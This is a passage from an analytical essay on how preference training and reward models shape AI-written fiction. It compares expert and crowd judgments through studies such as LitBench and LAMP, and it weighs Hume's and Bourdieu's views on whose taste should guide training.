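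A model that writes A's and B's in proportion to readers' votes scores poorly overall, because every B lowers the average reward and the penalty for writing more A's is small. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that a weak penalty makes concentrated output the target of training, so the concentration is not a fault.

The same arithmetic applies when experts have some of the votes.

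| Experts' share of the votes | Pooled choices for A | Reward of A minus reward of B | Trained model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0.28 | 94% |
| 10% | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 23% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |
| 50% | 42% | −0.32 | 4% |
| 100% | 27% | −0.99 | 0.005% |

Raising the experts' share from 10% to 30% moves the pooled vote by only 6 points, but it cuts A from 83% of the model's output to 31%. If a developer pooled the experiment's actual votes, the model would write A about 79% of the time. Small changes in who is recruited can therefore greatly change what the model writes. Training amplifies whichever preference is ahead, so if only experts voted, the model would almost never write A, even though they chose it more than a quarter of the time.

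These percentages are the theoretical optimum for two texts. A real model chooses among a practically unlimited number of texts, its reward model makes errors, and developers may stop training early, so the ratio of plain to distinctive stories is unlikely to be exactly 17 to 1. Still, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that traced a loss of variety to preference training rather than to the fine-tuning before it.

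Equal starting odds are also unlikely. Suppose the starting model already writes A nine times as often as B. General readers' votes would then produce odds of about 150 to 1 in favor of A, and experts would need 42% of the votes, not 23%, to make A and B equally likely. In the extreme case, the starting model almost never writes B, and even strong preferences for B can't restore it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this "preference collapse".

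### Is amplification a mistake?

If a model has no information about its reader, always writing A is the best way to please that reader, because it matches the reader's choice 57% of the time. Writing A 57% of the time and B 43% of the time would match it only 51% of the time (0.57² + 0.43²).

Amplification also removes error. Slocum and colleagues trained models on a preference dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement is probably random. If 57% of raters choose the better text and the rest choose the other by mistake, we want the model to write the better text nearly always, for the same reason that we trust a majority vote.

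The case against amplification is strongest when the disagreement reflects settled taste and the model writes for millions of people. The 43% then hardly ever get what they want, and the 57% get the same kind of story repeatedly. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found at least one of 11 words in 88.3% of 20,000 stories by four models. The researchers could not explain this by how common such stories were in the training data. A reader who liked the first story about Elias the lighthouse keeper may not want a tenth. Pairwise choices can't capture that, because each rater sees two texts rather than the model's whole output.

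Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, so that developers can control variety separately from closeness to the starting model. At one setting, the model in the example would write A about 57% of the time. In their experiments, settings between that one and ordinary training gave the best results, because quality fell when the output became too varied.

### Why a crowd's disagreement doesn't protect it

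Any two general readers in the blind comparison would have agreed on only about 55% of pairs, but the third step uses their average vote, which can still lean one way.

Preference training can cancel out strong tastes that divide readers and amplify a weak one they share. Suppose half the readers in a crowd love long sentences, half hate them, and all very slightly prefer a happy ending. Sentence length decides most of their choices, so they often disagree. Over thousands of comparisons, though, long sentences win as often as they lose and earn no reward, while happy endings win a little more than half the time and earn a small one. The trained model will keep the starting model's mixture of sentence lengths but write happy endings almost every time.

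Collecting more preference data doesn't remove a taste that raters share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about raters' taste for conventional responses.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much raters favor predictable text. They used two language models without preference training to calculate how predictable each response was in 6,874 pairs that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to score the more predictable response as more helpful.

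To see what this does in training, the researchers split the reward into a text's merit and a bonus for familiarity, t × ln π₀(y), where t is the strength of the raters' liking for familiar text. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum changes it to:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + t/β) × e^(merit/β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". If t and β are both 0.1, the first exponent is 2. In that case, if the starting model writes a familiar ending four times as often as a surprising one of equal merit, the trained model will write it 16 times as often. The familiarity bonus acts as a tie-breaker, so it matters most when many texts are equally good, as they often are in fiction.

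The value of 0.1 for t is invented. Zhang and colleagues estimated 0.57 and 0.65 with their two models, but they measured predictability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of a whole text, so their estimates can't simply replace the 0.1. Their raters were judging helpfulness, and a predictable answer may really be more helpful because it is clearer. The study is good evidence that raters share a preference for familiar text, but weaker evidence of how strong that preference is when they judge stories.

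### A voting rule that nobody chose

Pooling has less obvious effects when there are more than two texts. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry equation ranks texts by their Borda count. In an election by Borda count, a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. A text's Borda count is the average chance that a rater prefers it to another text. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit it, and pairs drawn at random from all the texts.

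In an invented example, 60 general readers and 40 experts compare three stories. The general readers rank the plain story first, the lyrical one second and the obscure one third. The experts rank the lyrical story first, the obscure one second and the plain one third.

| Story | Preferred to the plain story | Preferred to the lyrical story | Preferred to the obscure story | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
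| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Lyrical | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Obscure | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The lyrical story gets the highest reward, although most people prefer the plain one. It wins for the same reason a compromise novel can win a prize when a jury adds up its scores. If the developer had left out the obscure story, which nobody ranked first, the plain story would have won by 60 votes to 40. The choice of texts to compare can therefore change the result as much as the choice of raters.

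Borda counts are also open to the kind of tactical voting that worried Claire Squires on the Saltire jury. If the general readers pretended to prefer the obscure story to the lyrical one, the lyrical story's average would drop to 40%, and the plain story would win.

A minority can influence a Borda count by ranking a text low, but not by feeling strongly about it. Suppose 80 general readers would enjoy a plain story at 7 out of 10 and a lyrical one at 6, while 20 experts would enjoy them at 2 and 9. The lyrical story has the higher average, 6.6 against 6.0. But each rater's choice counts equally, whether they prefer a story by one point or seven, and 80% choose the plain one. If the model was equally likely to write either story before training, then with a β of 0.1 the trained model writes the plain one about a million times as often.

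Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of an AI adviser for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so training removes information the poorer minority badly needs.

The same researchers proved that no method, Bradley-Terry or otherwise, can always recover average enjoyment from pairwise choices alone, because the choices don't record how much anyone enjoyed either option. Scores out of 10 would record this, but harsh and generous raters would use the scale differently. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that when users' tastes vary, the standard methods can, in the worst case, fall arbitrarily far short of the best achievable average satisfaction. This result is not an estimate of how the methods usually perform.

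Pairwise choices do put texts in the same order as average enjoyment if readers' tastes are spread around the average in the same way for every text. Literary prose probably breaks this condition, since novels with less predictable prose tend to have slightly more divided ratings. But ignoring strength of feeling has advantages too. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. And the blind comparison shows that the experts agreed with one another more than the general readers did, not that they felt more strongly.

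### Would better raters solve the problem?

Developers screen raters and give them instructions, which could change the 57% in the example. But screening alone may make the leaning stronger. If a fifth of the general readers were clicking at random, the rest must have chosen A 58.75% of the time to produce an average of 57%. Removing the random clickers would raise the trained odds from about 17 to 1 to about 34 to 1. Chakrabarty and colleagues had already excluded people who rushed, and planned to exclude those whose explanations were generic or contradicted their choices. The remaining readers still leaned towards AI prose.

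Instructions are more promising because they can change what raters look for. If a guide to spotting clichés lowered general readers' preference for A from 57% to 49%, the trained model would write B more often than A. Whether a guide would have that effect needs to be tested.

Another reply is that developers can hire professional writers as raters, which raises the experts' share of the votes. In the example, a 23% share is enough. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $7.50 for each comparison of quality and general readers about $15 an hour, so if a general reader takes five minutes per comparison, an expert's vote costs six times as much. A developer with only 10% expert votes could instead count each of them about 2.7 times. But the experts would need to resemble this MFA panel, and with Claude's prose, even giving experts half the votes would not have been enough.

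Professional writers can change the starting odds by writing examples for the model to imitate before preference training. Suppose their examples make the model four times as likely to write B as A. Preference training on general readers' votes alone would still shift the odds to about 4 to 1 in favour of A, undoing much of the writers' work.

A developer doesn't always have to choose between a text for experts and a text for the crowd. After Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on novelists' books, experts chose its passages 58% of the time and general readers 70%. Any mixture of the two groups would then favour the fine-tuned model's passages, so it would matter much less who votes. Writers might do more good by giving the model something that both groups like.

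The third reply is that a reward model can take the kind of reader into account instead of giving each text a single reward for everyone. It could give A the higher reward for general readers and B the higher reward for experts, so neither group's preferences would override the other's. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of preferences for personalising creative writing in this way. Developers may not need to ask readers about their background, because when Marco and colleagues grouped readers by their choices alone, most experts and most lay readers fell into different groups.

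Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to find where such information is needed. Their reward model estimates a range of rewards for each text instead of a single number, and a wide range suggests that raters applied different standards. The researchers tested it on chatbot responses that some raters had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Differences between the responses explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness judgments and 77% for the harmlessness judgments, but only 53% for the two combined. The same method might identify passages on which experts and general readers disagree, although the researchers did not try it on fiction.

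Telling the model which group a reader belongs to would remove the pooling but not the amplification. A general reader would still get A 94% of the time, including the many who would prefer B. Because general readers disagree with one another so often, sorting readers into two groups would serve experts much better than it would serve general readers. To do better, a model would have to learn each reader's tastes, which can change with the occasion. An editor who spends the day on literary fiction may want a plain thriller in the evening.

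## What happens when models learn from expert or crowd judgments?

The calculations about preference training assumed that a reward model predicts readers' choices perfectly. Real reward models make mistakes, and they can learn to favour stories for reasons that have little to do with taste, such as length. Comparing judgments collected from different kinds of people is one way to find out what these models learn.

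Fein and colleagues built LitBench from the votes of Reddit users. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a test based on the scores of 11 evaluators who had eight hours of training. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used LAMP, a set of AI-written paragraphs that writers from MFA programmes had edited.

| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench | LAMP |
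|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Reddit users | 11 trained evaluators | MFA writers |
| Training pairs | 43,827 | None | 1,000 |
| Test pairs | 2,480 | 1,800 | 1,206 |
| Accuracy on these judges' choices | 78% | 82% at best | 73% |
| Accuracy on another group's choices | 57% (crowd workers) | No test | 51% (LMArena users) |

### Votes from Reddit users

LitBench's stories come from a Reddit forum where some users post ideas and others write stories in response. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the later story had clearly more votes. The longer story won in about 65% of those pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

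Skipping these steps changed what a reward model learned. When the researchers trained a small language model on 1.03 million pairs without balancing the lengths, it scored the longer story much higher in most pairs, and its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%. With 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting times either, accuracy levelled off at 65%. Both sets were many times larger than LitBench, but the extra votes did not make up for their bias.

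Before training on LitBench, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters correctly predicted which story got more votes in 58% of the test pairs. After training, it was right in 78%, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model that wasn't trained on the votes. The researchers also read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke, while many losing ones were dry or confusing.

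To test whether other readers shared this taste, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Forty-six crowd workers then compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest. They chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring story 41%.

That sounds poor for the best and worst of 64 stories, but readers' disagreements limit how accurate any model can be. Suppose a share s of readers prefer the more popular of two stories. Two random readers agree if both choose it or both reject it, so:

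agreement = s² + (1 − s)²

s = 1/2 + √((agreement − 1/2) / 2)

In the blind comparison of human and AI passages, two general readers agreed on about 55% of pairs, as they would if about 66% of readers chose the more popular passage in each pair. Even a model that always picked the more popular passage would match at most 66% of those readers' individual choices. If the crowd workers agreed with one another about as often, the reward model's accuracy was roughly halfway between guessing, at 50%, and that limit.

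The MFA panel agreed on about 76% of pairs when the AI was only prompted, which limits a model's accuracy in predicting the panel's choices to 86%. A model trained on expert choices can therefore look more accurate than one trained on crowd choices just because experts are easier to predict.

### Edits by trained writers

The LAMP reward model learned from pairs that ranked the edited version of an AI paragraph above the original, and from quality scores for both versions. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu tested it on five collections totaling 4,729 judgments. The table compares it with o3, an OpenAI model that was not trained on the edits, and with the AI detector Pangram.

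| Collection and judges | LAMP reward model | o3 | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI passages (experts) | 99.8% | 67.7% | 100% |
| *Art or Artifice?* stories (experts) | 80.6% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
| AI paragraphs and edited versions (experts) | 72.6% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Award-winning authors and MFA imitators (experts) | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| Texts by two AI models (LMArena users) | 51.0% | 59.6% | 48.4% |

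The reward model averaged 80% on the four expert collections, but its result on LMArena was indistinguishable from guessing, which lowered its overall average to 74%. The 95% confidence interval for LMArena, based on 1,959 pairs, is about 49% to 53%.

The researchers suggest that LMArena votes may be noisy, and no system they tested reached 60% accuracy on them. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because o3 reached almost 60%, so the users' choices followed some pattern that the LAMP model missed. The LAMP model's scores were almost unrelated to those choices. If the users had simply wanted the opposite of what the writers wanted, the model's accuracy would have been well below 50%.

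This is the most direct test in this report of whether a model trained on expert judgments can predict a crowd's choices, but the texts differed as well as the judges. The reward model was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, while the LMArena texts were as long as 2,500 words.

The reward model may also have learned to recognise AI prose more than good prose. Every training pair set an AI draft against a version that a person had improved, and the detector did just as well at separating human passages from AI ones. The comparison between award-winning authors and their imitators is more informative because it contains no AI text. The reward model scored 67% there and the detector was near chance, so the model had learned something besides how to detect AI text. But o3, which was given none of the edits, did equally well.

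### Do general-purpose reward models recognise good prose?

The 11 evaluators behind WritingPreferenceBench fall between an expert panel and a crowd. They came from a professional annotation service and had to pass a test in criticising creative texts. Ying and colleagues had them score AI-written texts from 0 to 3, and kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same one and the scores were at least a point apart. The researchers also screened out texts with serious errors and tried to match the lengths within each pair, so that the two texts would differ only in style, creativity and emotional effect. The texts ranged from poems and fantasy stories to slogans and product manuals.

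The researchers report that ordinary reward models, which only output a score, averaged 52.7% on these pairs. The three reward models that write out their reasoning first averaged about 65% across both languages, an advantage of 12 points. The 81.8% that the researchers report for reasoning models is the best model's score on the English pairs alone.

Even the 52.7% is a little doubtful. One of the four ordinary reward models was built to judge mathematics, and two of the four have nearly identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error.

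None of these reward models had learned from the 11 evaluators, so their low scores don't show whether a model could learn those evaluators' taste. The scores do suggest that a general-purpose reward model may give almost no useful guidance on style once obvious errors are gone. The study didn't compare the evaluators' choices with those of untrained readers.

More recent language models have not done much better as judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 263 of the pairs, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 scored 53%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58% and a version of Qwen3 64%. Giving the judges a written rubric changed most results by less than 1.5 points, although it raised GPT-5.2's score to 57%.

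### How much of a crowd's taste can a rubric capture?

A rubric may fail because a model applies it badly, or because people's preferences depend on things that nobody wrote down. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher and colleagues tried to measure the second problem. They collected decisions that people had already made in fiction and six other fields, such as upvotes, awards and acceptances. They then built three kinds of predictor:

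- Programs measured features such as how a story was divided into paragraphs.
- For the rubrics, a language model scored each story on written criteria, such as whether its rhythm held up when read aloud. A second model combined these scores.
- The full model was a language model that the researchers trained directly on the texts and the decisions.

They compared the predictors by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen popular story a higher score than a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows the results for four kinds of decision about fiction.

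| Decision | Texts | Programs | Rubrics | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users upvoted a story | 7,008 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Readers followed a serial on the site RoyalRoad | 3,604 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| A publisher accepted a novel through Kindle Scout | 726 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| A guest editor chose a story for the Wigleaf Top 50 | 1,568 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The researchers treat whatever the full model can predict as the group's shared preference. On the Reddit stories, the full model's AUC is 0.29 above guessing and the rubrics' AUC is 0.165 above guessing, so the rubrics capture 57% of the shared preference. The remaining 43% is the articulability gap. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the rubrics' AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that adding more would never raise it above 0.668.

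But the full model can also use cues that have nothing to do with quality. For example, the researchers first took many of the winning Wigleaf stories from live web pages and all the losing ones from an internet archive, so a page's source predicted the winners with an AUC of 0.90. They fixed this by taking every story from the archive.

Spangher and colleagues estimate that removing such cues would lower the full model's AUC on the Reddit stories from 0.79 to about 0.73. If the rubrics' own AUC stayed the same, the rubrics would then capture about 72% of the shared preference and miss 28%. Their own estimate of the part missed is higher, at 34% to 43%, perhaps because removing the cues weakens the rubrics too. The 57% is therefore the low end of a plausible range.

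The two predictors ranked stories differently. For a prompt about a necromancer, the story the rubrics ranked highest was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with full marks for rising tension and payoff and none for voice. The full model's top story was a first-person account without dialogue, with full marks for voice and none for rising tension or payoff. Across 7,236 AI stories, the rubrics favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

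This is surprising, because the full model had learned from a crowd, and voice and subtext are what experts tend to praise. Users of a story-writing forum may care more about these qualities than the general readers in the blind comparison. Either way, crowd votes don't always teach a model to prefer plain prose.

The rubrics did include criteria for voice, so people had managed to put it into words. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the language model scored voice badly or because the criteria were too vague. Spangher and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would raise the rubrics' AUC by at most 0.031 on any task. That is about a quarter of the original 0.125 gap on the Reddit stories, but about half of the gap that remains after removing the misleading cues.

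### Are editors' choices easier to explain?

Spangher and colleagues report no articulability gap for curated lists of fiction. This doesn't necessarily mean that editors, unlike crowds, can state the standards they follow.

The evidence for this comes from the Wigleaf Top 50, a yearly list of very short stories, where every predictor performed close to chance. The guest editor chooses from a longlist that another editor has already made, so even the losing stories are good. Experts have trouble agreeing about a prize shortlist for the same reason. The full model was also trained on only 1,246 stories, and the researchers found that gaps grow with more data. The lack of a gap probably means that none of the predictors learned much about the editors' taste.

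The other editorial decisions don't settle the question. For Kindle Scout, a programme in which readers nominated unpublished novels and a publisher chose among them, the full model's AUC has a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.94, and the rubrics' 0.74 is well inside it. The publisher also saw the whole manuscript, while the predictors had only an excerpt. RoyalRoad's magazine supplied 26 winning stories, too few to train a full model.

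The evidence from all seven fields together is better. Across 28 tasks, rubrics captured the largest share of the shared preference when the judgments were curated choices and the smallest when they were votes. But the differences within a field can be small. For academic papers, the share was 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations.

Votes are harder to explain, perhaps partly because they mix people with different standards. Spangher and colleagues found such a mix when they predicted which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit communities. Using one set of rubric weights for all four gave an AUC of 0.61, far below the full model's 0.89. Fitting separate weights for each community raised the rubrics' AUC to between 0.70 and 0.84. Much of what had looked impossible to put into words was disagreement about which rules mattered. A developer who pools editors' and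 general readers' choices could likewise conclude, wrongly, that good prose is indescribable. Separate weights for each genre did not help with the Reddit upvotes, though, so pooling genres can't explain the gap there.

We can't tell from these results how often editors and voters would choose the same story, because the two groups judged different stories. The closest comparison is of academic papers with both prizes and citations. The criteria that predicted prizes also tended to predict citations, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But people don't cite a paper for its prose, and the correlation compares criteria rather than the judges' choices.

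### What a rubric leaves out of training

If a developer rewards a language model only for meeting written criteria, the training doesn't encourage qualities the criteria miss, and may even reduce them. Similarly, a writer paid for rising tension and dialogue will write fewer quiet monologues, including good ones.

Spangher and colleagues looked for signs of this by having both predictors rank the same AI texts on several tasks. On average, the text that the full model ranked highest was at about the 70th percentile of the rubrics' ranking, while the text that the rubrics ranked highest was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Choosing by rubric therefore meant a bigger drop in the other ranking than choosing by the full model did.

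The researchers had no human choices for these texts, so the rankings can't show which favourite people would have preferred. On real Reddit stories, where the votes are known, the full model picked the upvoted story 6 percentage points more often than the rubrics did, with a confidence interval of 1 to 11. It is reasonable to infer that rubric-based training would wear away the unstated part of people's taste, but the researchers haven't shown this, because they did not train a language model on either predictor.

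### Can experts' reasons teach more than their choices?

A choice between two texts shows little about why the judge made it. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu tested whether adding reasons helps a model learn from such choices. Two professional writers supplied five examples of reasoned criticism, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet imitated them to write reasons for every pair of LAMP paragraphs. A Llama model trained on the pairs alone averaged 58% accuracy on the five collections. The same model averaged 70% when trained with reasons as well, even though it received none during the test.

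In LitBench, reasons had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell from about 78% to 72% when reward models learned to write out their reasoning before choosing. The reasons they trained on came from GPT-4.1, which explained Reddit users' votes after the fact and may have guessed wrongly. The models also had to write their own reasons during the test. These differences make it hard to say whether reasons help less with crowd judgments or whether the method was worse.

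In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) trained a model on about 100 examples of experts' step-by-step reasoning. On 20 literary examples, the effect of literary constraints on the model's predictions grew by half a standard deviation after training (p = 0.041).

This evidence is very tentative. The p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only improvements, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The measure describes the model's predictions, so it doesn't show that experts or anyone else would prefer the model's writing. Zou and Xu observe that most public datasets for this kind of training cover the craft of writing but contain little about how an audience will react or whether events in a story make sense.

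### From scoring prose to writing it

An accurate reward model is useful to a developer only if its scores lead to better writing. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu tested whether they do, without further preference training. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the two models that had learned from the LAMP edits then revised each draft 20 times, and the reward model scored the revisions. Nine writers from MFA programmes ranked three versions of each text.

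| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Revision with the highest score | 1.58 |
| Random revision | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

The random revisions came from the same models as the top-scoring ones, so the difference between them must come from the reward model's selection. This is good evidence that expert edits can teach a model to find prose that other experts like. A writer agreed with the reward model only 55% of the time when two versions scored within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. No general readers ranked the texts, so we don't know whether they would like the top-scoring revisions less than the random ones.

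The researchers also used a reward model to compare the writing of different language models. Sites such as LMArena rank models by users' votes, and the LAMP model's 51% accuracy on those votes suggests that the two methods could produce quite different rankings. GPT-4.5, for example, had a reputation as the best model for writing, but the reward model scored it no higher than its rivals. The reward model's ranking isn't the same as one by professional writers, though, because the researchers had first added paragraphs by five award-winning authors to its training data and given each paragraph a perfect 10. This partly explains the high scores that award-winning authors received in the comparison.

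Evidence that crowd judgments give AI prose its particular style is less direct. Fein and colleagues showed that a reward model trained on unbalanced votes scores longer text higher, but they did not use it to train a language model. Zhang and colleagues found that raters favoured predictable text, and worked out mathematically what effect that preference would have in training.

A direct test would train two copies of one language model on the same pairs of texts, one using experts' choices and the other using a crowd's. Both groups would then read what the two copies write. Comparing models trained on LitBench and LAMP can't replace this test, because the two collections differ in their texts and size as well as their judges, and voting for a story is a different task from editing one. The blind comparison of human and AI passages has both groups' choices on the same texts, but only for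 240 pairs, about a quarter of the number that the LAMP reward model was trained on.

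## Whose judgments should be used to train and test writing models?

Suppose a company trains one copy of a model on experts' choices and another on a crowd's, and each group prefers the copy trained on its own choices. The company can't settle which copy to release by running more surveys of readers' preferences. The company could defer to experts because they know more about prose, defer to the people who will read the model's writing, or try to serve several audiences separately.

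### The case for experts

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that people accept all tastes as equal only when the works being compared are close in merit. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby alongside John Milton would seem ridiculous. The view Hume was examining seems to rule out expertise, because it holds that beauty exists only in a reader's feelings and that a feeling can't be false.

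Hume's explanation was that some people perceive more than others. In a story from *Don Quixote*, two men taste wine from a barrel. Both think it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. Both men were right. Two MFA writers who admired the same image of a blue pot for different reasons may also both have noticed something real.

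According to Hume, good critics have sound sense and a delicate imagination, have practised judging the kind of art they are assessing, have compared many works, and are free from prejudice. Their "joint verdict" is the standard of taste. They also read a work more than once, because a "flutter or hurry of thought" spoils the first reading. The MFA panel fits much of this description, since its members had practice and the blind test prevented prejudice about particular authors. But they had similar training, and a flat payment per comparison gave them little reason to reread the passages.

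It is hard to recognise good critics without already knowing which works are good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics*, earlier commentators tended to accuse Hume of arguing in a circle, while more recent ones see a regress. We can choose critics by the five qualities, but then someone has to judge whether a critic's imagination is delicate enough. Hume replied that this is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. Researchers could partly test delicacy by planting faults in passages, such as a slip in point of view, and checking which judges notice them. That would show who perceives more, but not how much each fault should matter.

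Kaufman and Baer defend experts on the grounds of validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Agreement among judges doesn't establish validity. People who watched films in a language they didn't speak, without subtitles, might agree about which were best, but nobody would call their ratings valid. They hold that the experts in a field collectively define what is creative in it, so if novices disagree with them, the experts' opinions "should trump those of anyone else".

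The comparison with foreign films works for readers who can't follow a difficult poem, but less well for readers who understand a passage and want something else. One reader, for example, found the abstract passage about art and New York effective but preferred the easier one. Knowing more about prose doesn't obviously entitle an expert to overrule that preference.

Kaufman and Baer also limit which experts' judgments should count, since an expert on haiku might be a poor judge of sonnets. They concede that experts can miss the most original work, and that it may take a new generation to recognise it.

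### Do experts' favourites last?

If experts perceive lasting merit, the books they choose should stay in print longer than those they pass over. *Nominees, winners, and losers* (Ginsburgh and Weyers, 2013) tested this on the Booker Prize from 1969 to 1981, counting the new editions of each winner and losing finalist that appeared between 11 and 20 years after the prize. In eight of the 13 years, the most reissued losing finalist had more new editions than the winner. They tied in two years, and the winner led in three. Ginsburgh and Weyers suggest that juries should reward all the finalists equally.

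But they compared one winner with the best of several losers. In 1970, for example, the winner had three editions and the five losers had 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The jury missed the most reissued book but did better than an average pick. If juries had drawn the winners by lot, we would expect the winner to lead in only about two of the 13 years and trail in about nine. On the published counts, winners averaged 4.1 new editions and losing finalists 2.7. The winner also had more editions than the average for its rivals in 11 of the 13 years. (In 1974, when two books shared the prize, this uses the average of the two.)

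The researchers' results for films look similar. They counted how many of 15 lists of the best films, compiled by critics, readers and others, included each nominee for the Academy Award for best picture. In 35 of 66 years, the winner appeared on at least as many lists as any other nominee. A winner drawn at random from five nominees would have done so in roughly a fifth of the years, plus some for ties.

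These results favour the judges, but a prize can also make a work last. The best evidence comes from the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium, where pianists play in an order drawn by lot. In 11 competitions, 28 of the 44 pianists who finished in the top four had played in the last three days of the final, and only 16 in the first three. That split alone would be only moderately surprising if playing order had no effect, but Ginsburgh and Weyers cite more detailed tests that confirm the effect. They also cite research showing that pianists who ranked higher had more successful careers, even though some of them owed their rank partly to the draw.

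A Booker win likewise increases a book's sales and encourages publishers to reissue it. The winners' extra editions could therefore reflect the jury's good judgment, the publicity, or both. Ginsburgh and Weyers also couldn't tell how many copies each edition sold.

The comparison also leaves out most of the books that experts reject, because juries had shortlisted every losing finalist. A better test would follow the novels that publishers submitted but juries left off the shortlist, along with the bestsellers of the same years. Individual experts do make mistakes. Simon and Schuster rejected John Kennedy Toole's *A Confederacy of Dunces* in the 1960s, and it won a Pulitzer Prize in 1981. But another group of experts awarded that prize, so the case is stronger evidence against relying on one publisher than against relying on experts.

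### The case for readers

In *Distinction* (1984), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gives a reason to distrust experts' authority. French surveys had found that people's preferences in literature, painting and music were closely linked to their education and, to a lesser extent, their social origins. Bourdieu argued that people with schooling and leisure learn to value form over subject, then mistake this learned taste for a natural gift. Working-class theatre audiences, by contrast, resisted experiments that stopped them identifying with the characters. In Bourdieu's view, a taste for difficult art marks a person as educated and makes social differences seem deserved.

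If this is right, an MFA panel's preference for subtext may partly be a way of signaling membership in a social group. A model trained on the panel's choices would then impose that group's conventions on all its users.

Hume and Bourdieu agree that people must learn to judge art. Bourdieu wrote that someone who lacks the necessary knowledge "feels lost in a chaos of sounds and rhythms". But Hume thought that practice improves a person's judgment, while Bourdieu was interested in who gets the chance to practise and what status it brings them.

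A skill that depends on education can still be real. Radiologists need long, expensive training to read X-rays, and they see tumours that other people miss. *Bourdieu 1984*, a short critique on a University of Alberta website, makes a related objection. Food also marks social standing, but that isn't its main purpose, and the same may be true of literature. The critique adds that Bourdieu's sharp contrast between classes leaves out people with little education who appreciate art in sophisticated ways.

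Bourdieu's account also applies to popular taste, which comes from upbringing as much as experts' taste does. It therefore weakens the claim that experts are neutral, but it doesn't show that a crowd should decide instead.

A more direct argument for using readers' judgments is that the writing is for them. A bedtime story written by a model has failed if the parent who asked for it and their child dislike it, whatever a critic thinks. Readers of prize-winning novels are often less satisfied than readers of the losing finalists, so deferring to experts can lead to writing that satisfies readers less. Kaufman and colleagues, who generally favour expert judges, accept that novices may be better at predicting how well a film will sell.

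### Does a quick choice predict lasting satisfaction?

The argument from satisfaction supports training on crowd choices only if those choices predict what will satisfy readers. Developers usually ask people which of two short texts they prefer. Their answers may not predict whether they would be satisfied by a whole novel from the model, or by a new story from it every night.

None of the experiments comparing human and AI prose followed readers from an excerpt to the end of a book, so they don't show whether the quick choice is a good guide. The test of literary translations came closest. Readers' overall preference was about as strong over thirty pages as over short sections, but pairs of readers agreed less about the longer text. A preference between short sections may therefore be a fair guide to what a group will like but a poor one to which version a particular person will want to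 continue.

Hume gave a reason to distrust some quick choices: "florid and superficial" beauty pleases at first but "soon palls upon the taste". He was arguing from experience, without an experiment, and his point doesn't clearly favour experts or crowds. Readers might tire of familiar phrases in plain prose, and the slangy narrator whom experts liked in the Kant passage might also become irritating over 300 pages.

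Repetition could reverse a preference even if the first choice was sincere. Suppose a reader rates the first story in a familiar style 7 out of 10 for enjoyment, and each further one half a point lower than the last. Stories in a more varied style stay at 6. The familiar style scores higher in any test that uses one story of each kind. After five stories, total enjoyment is 30 points for either style, and after that the varied style is ahead.

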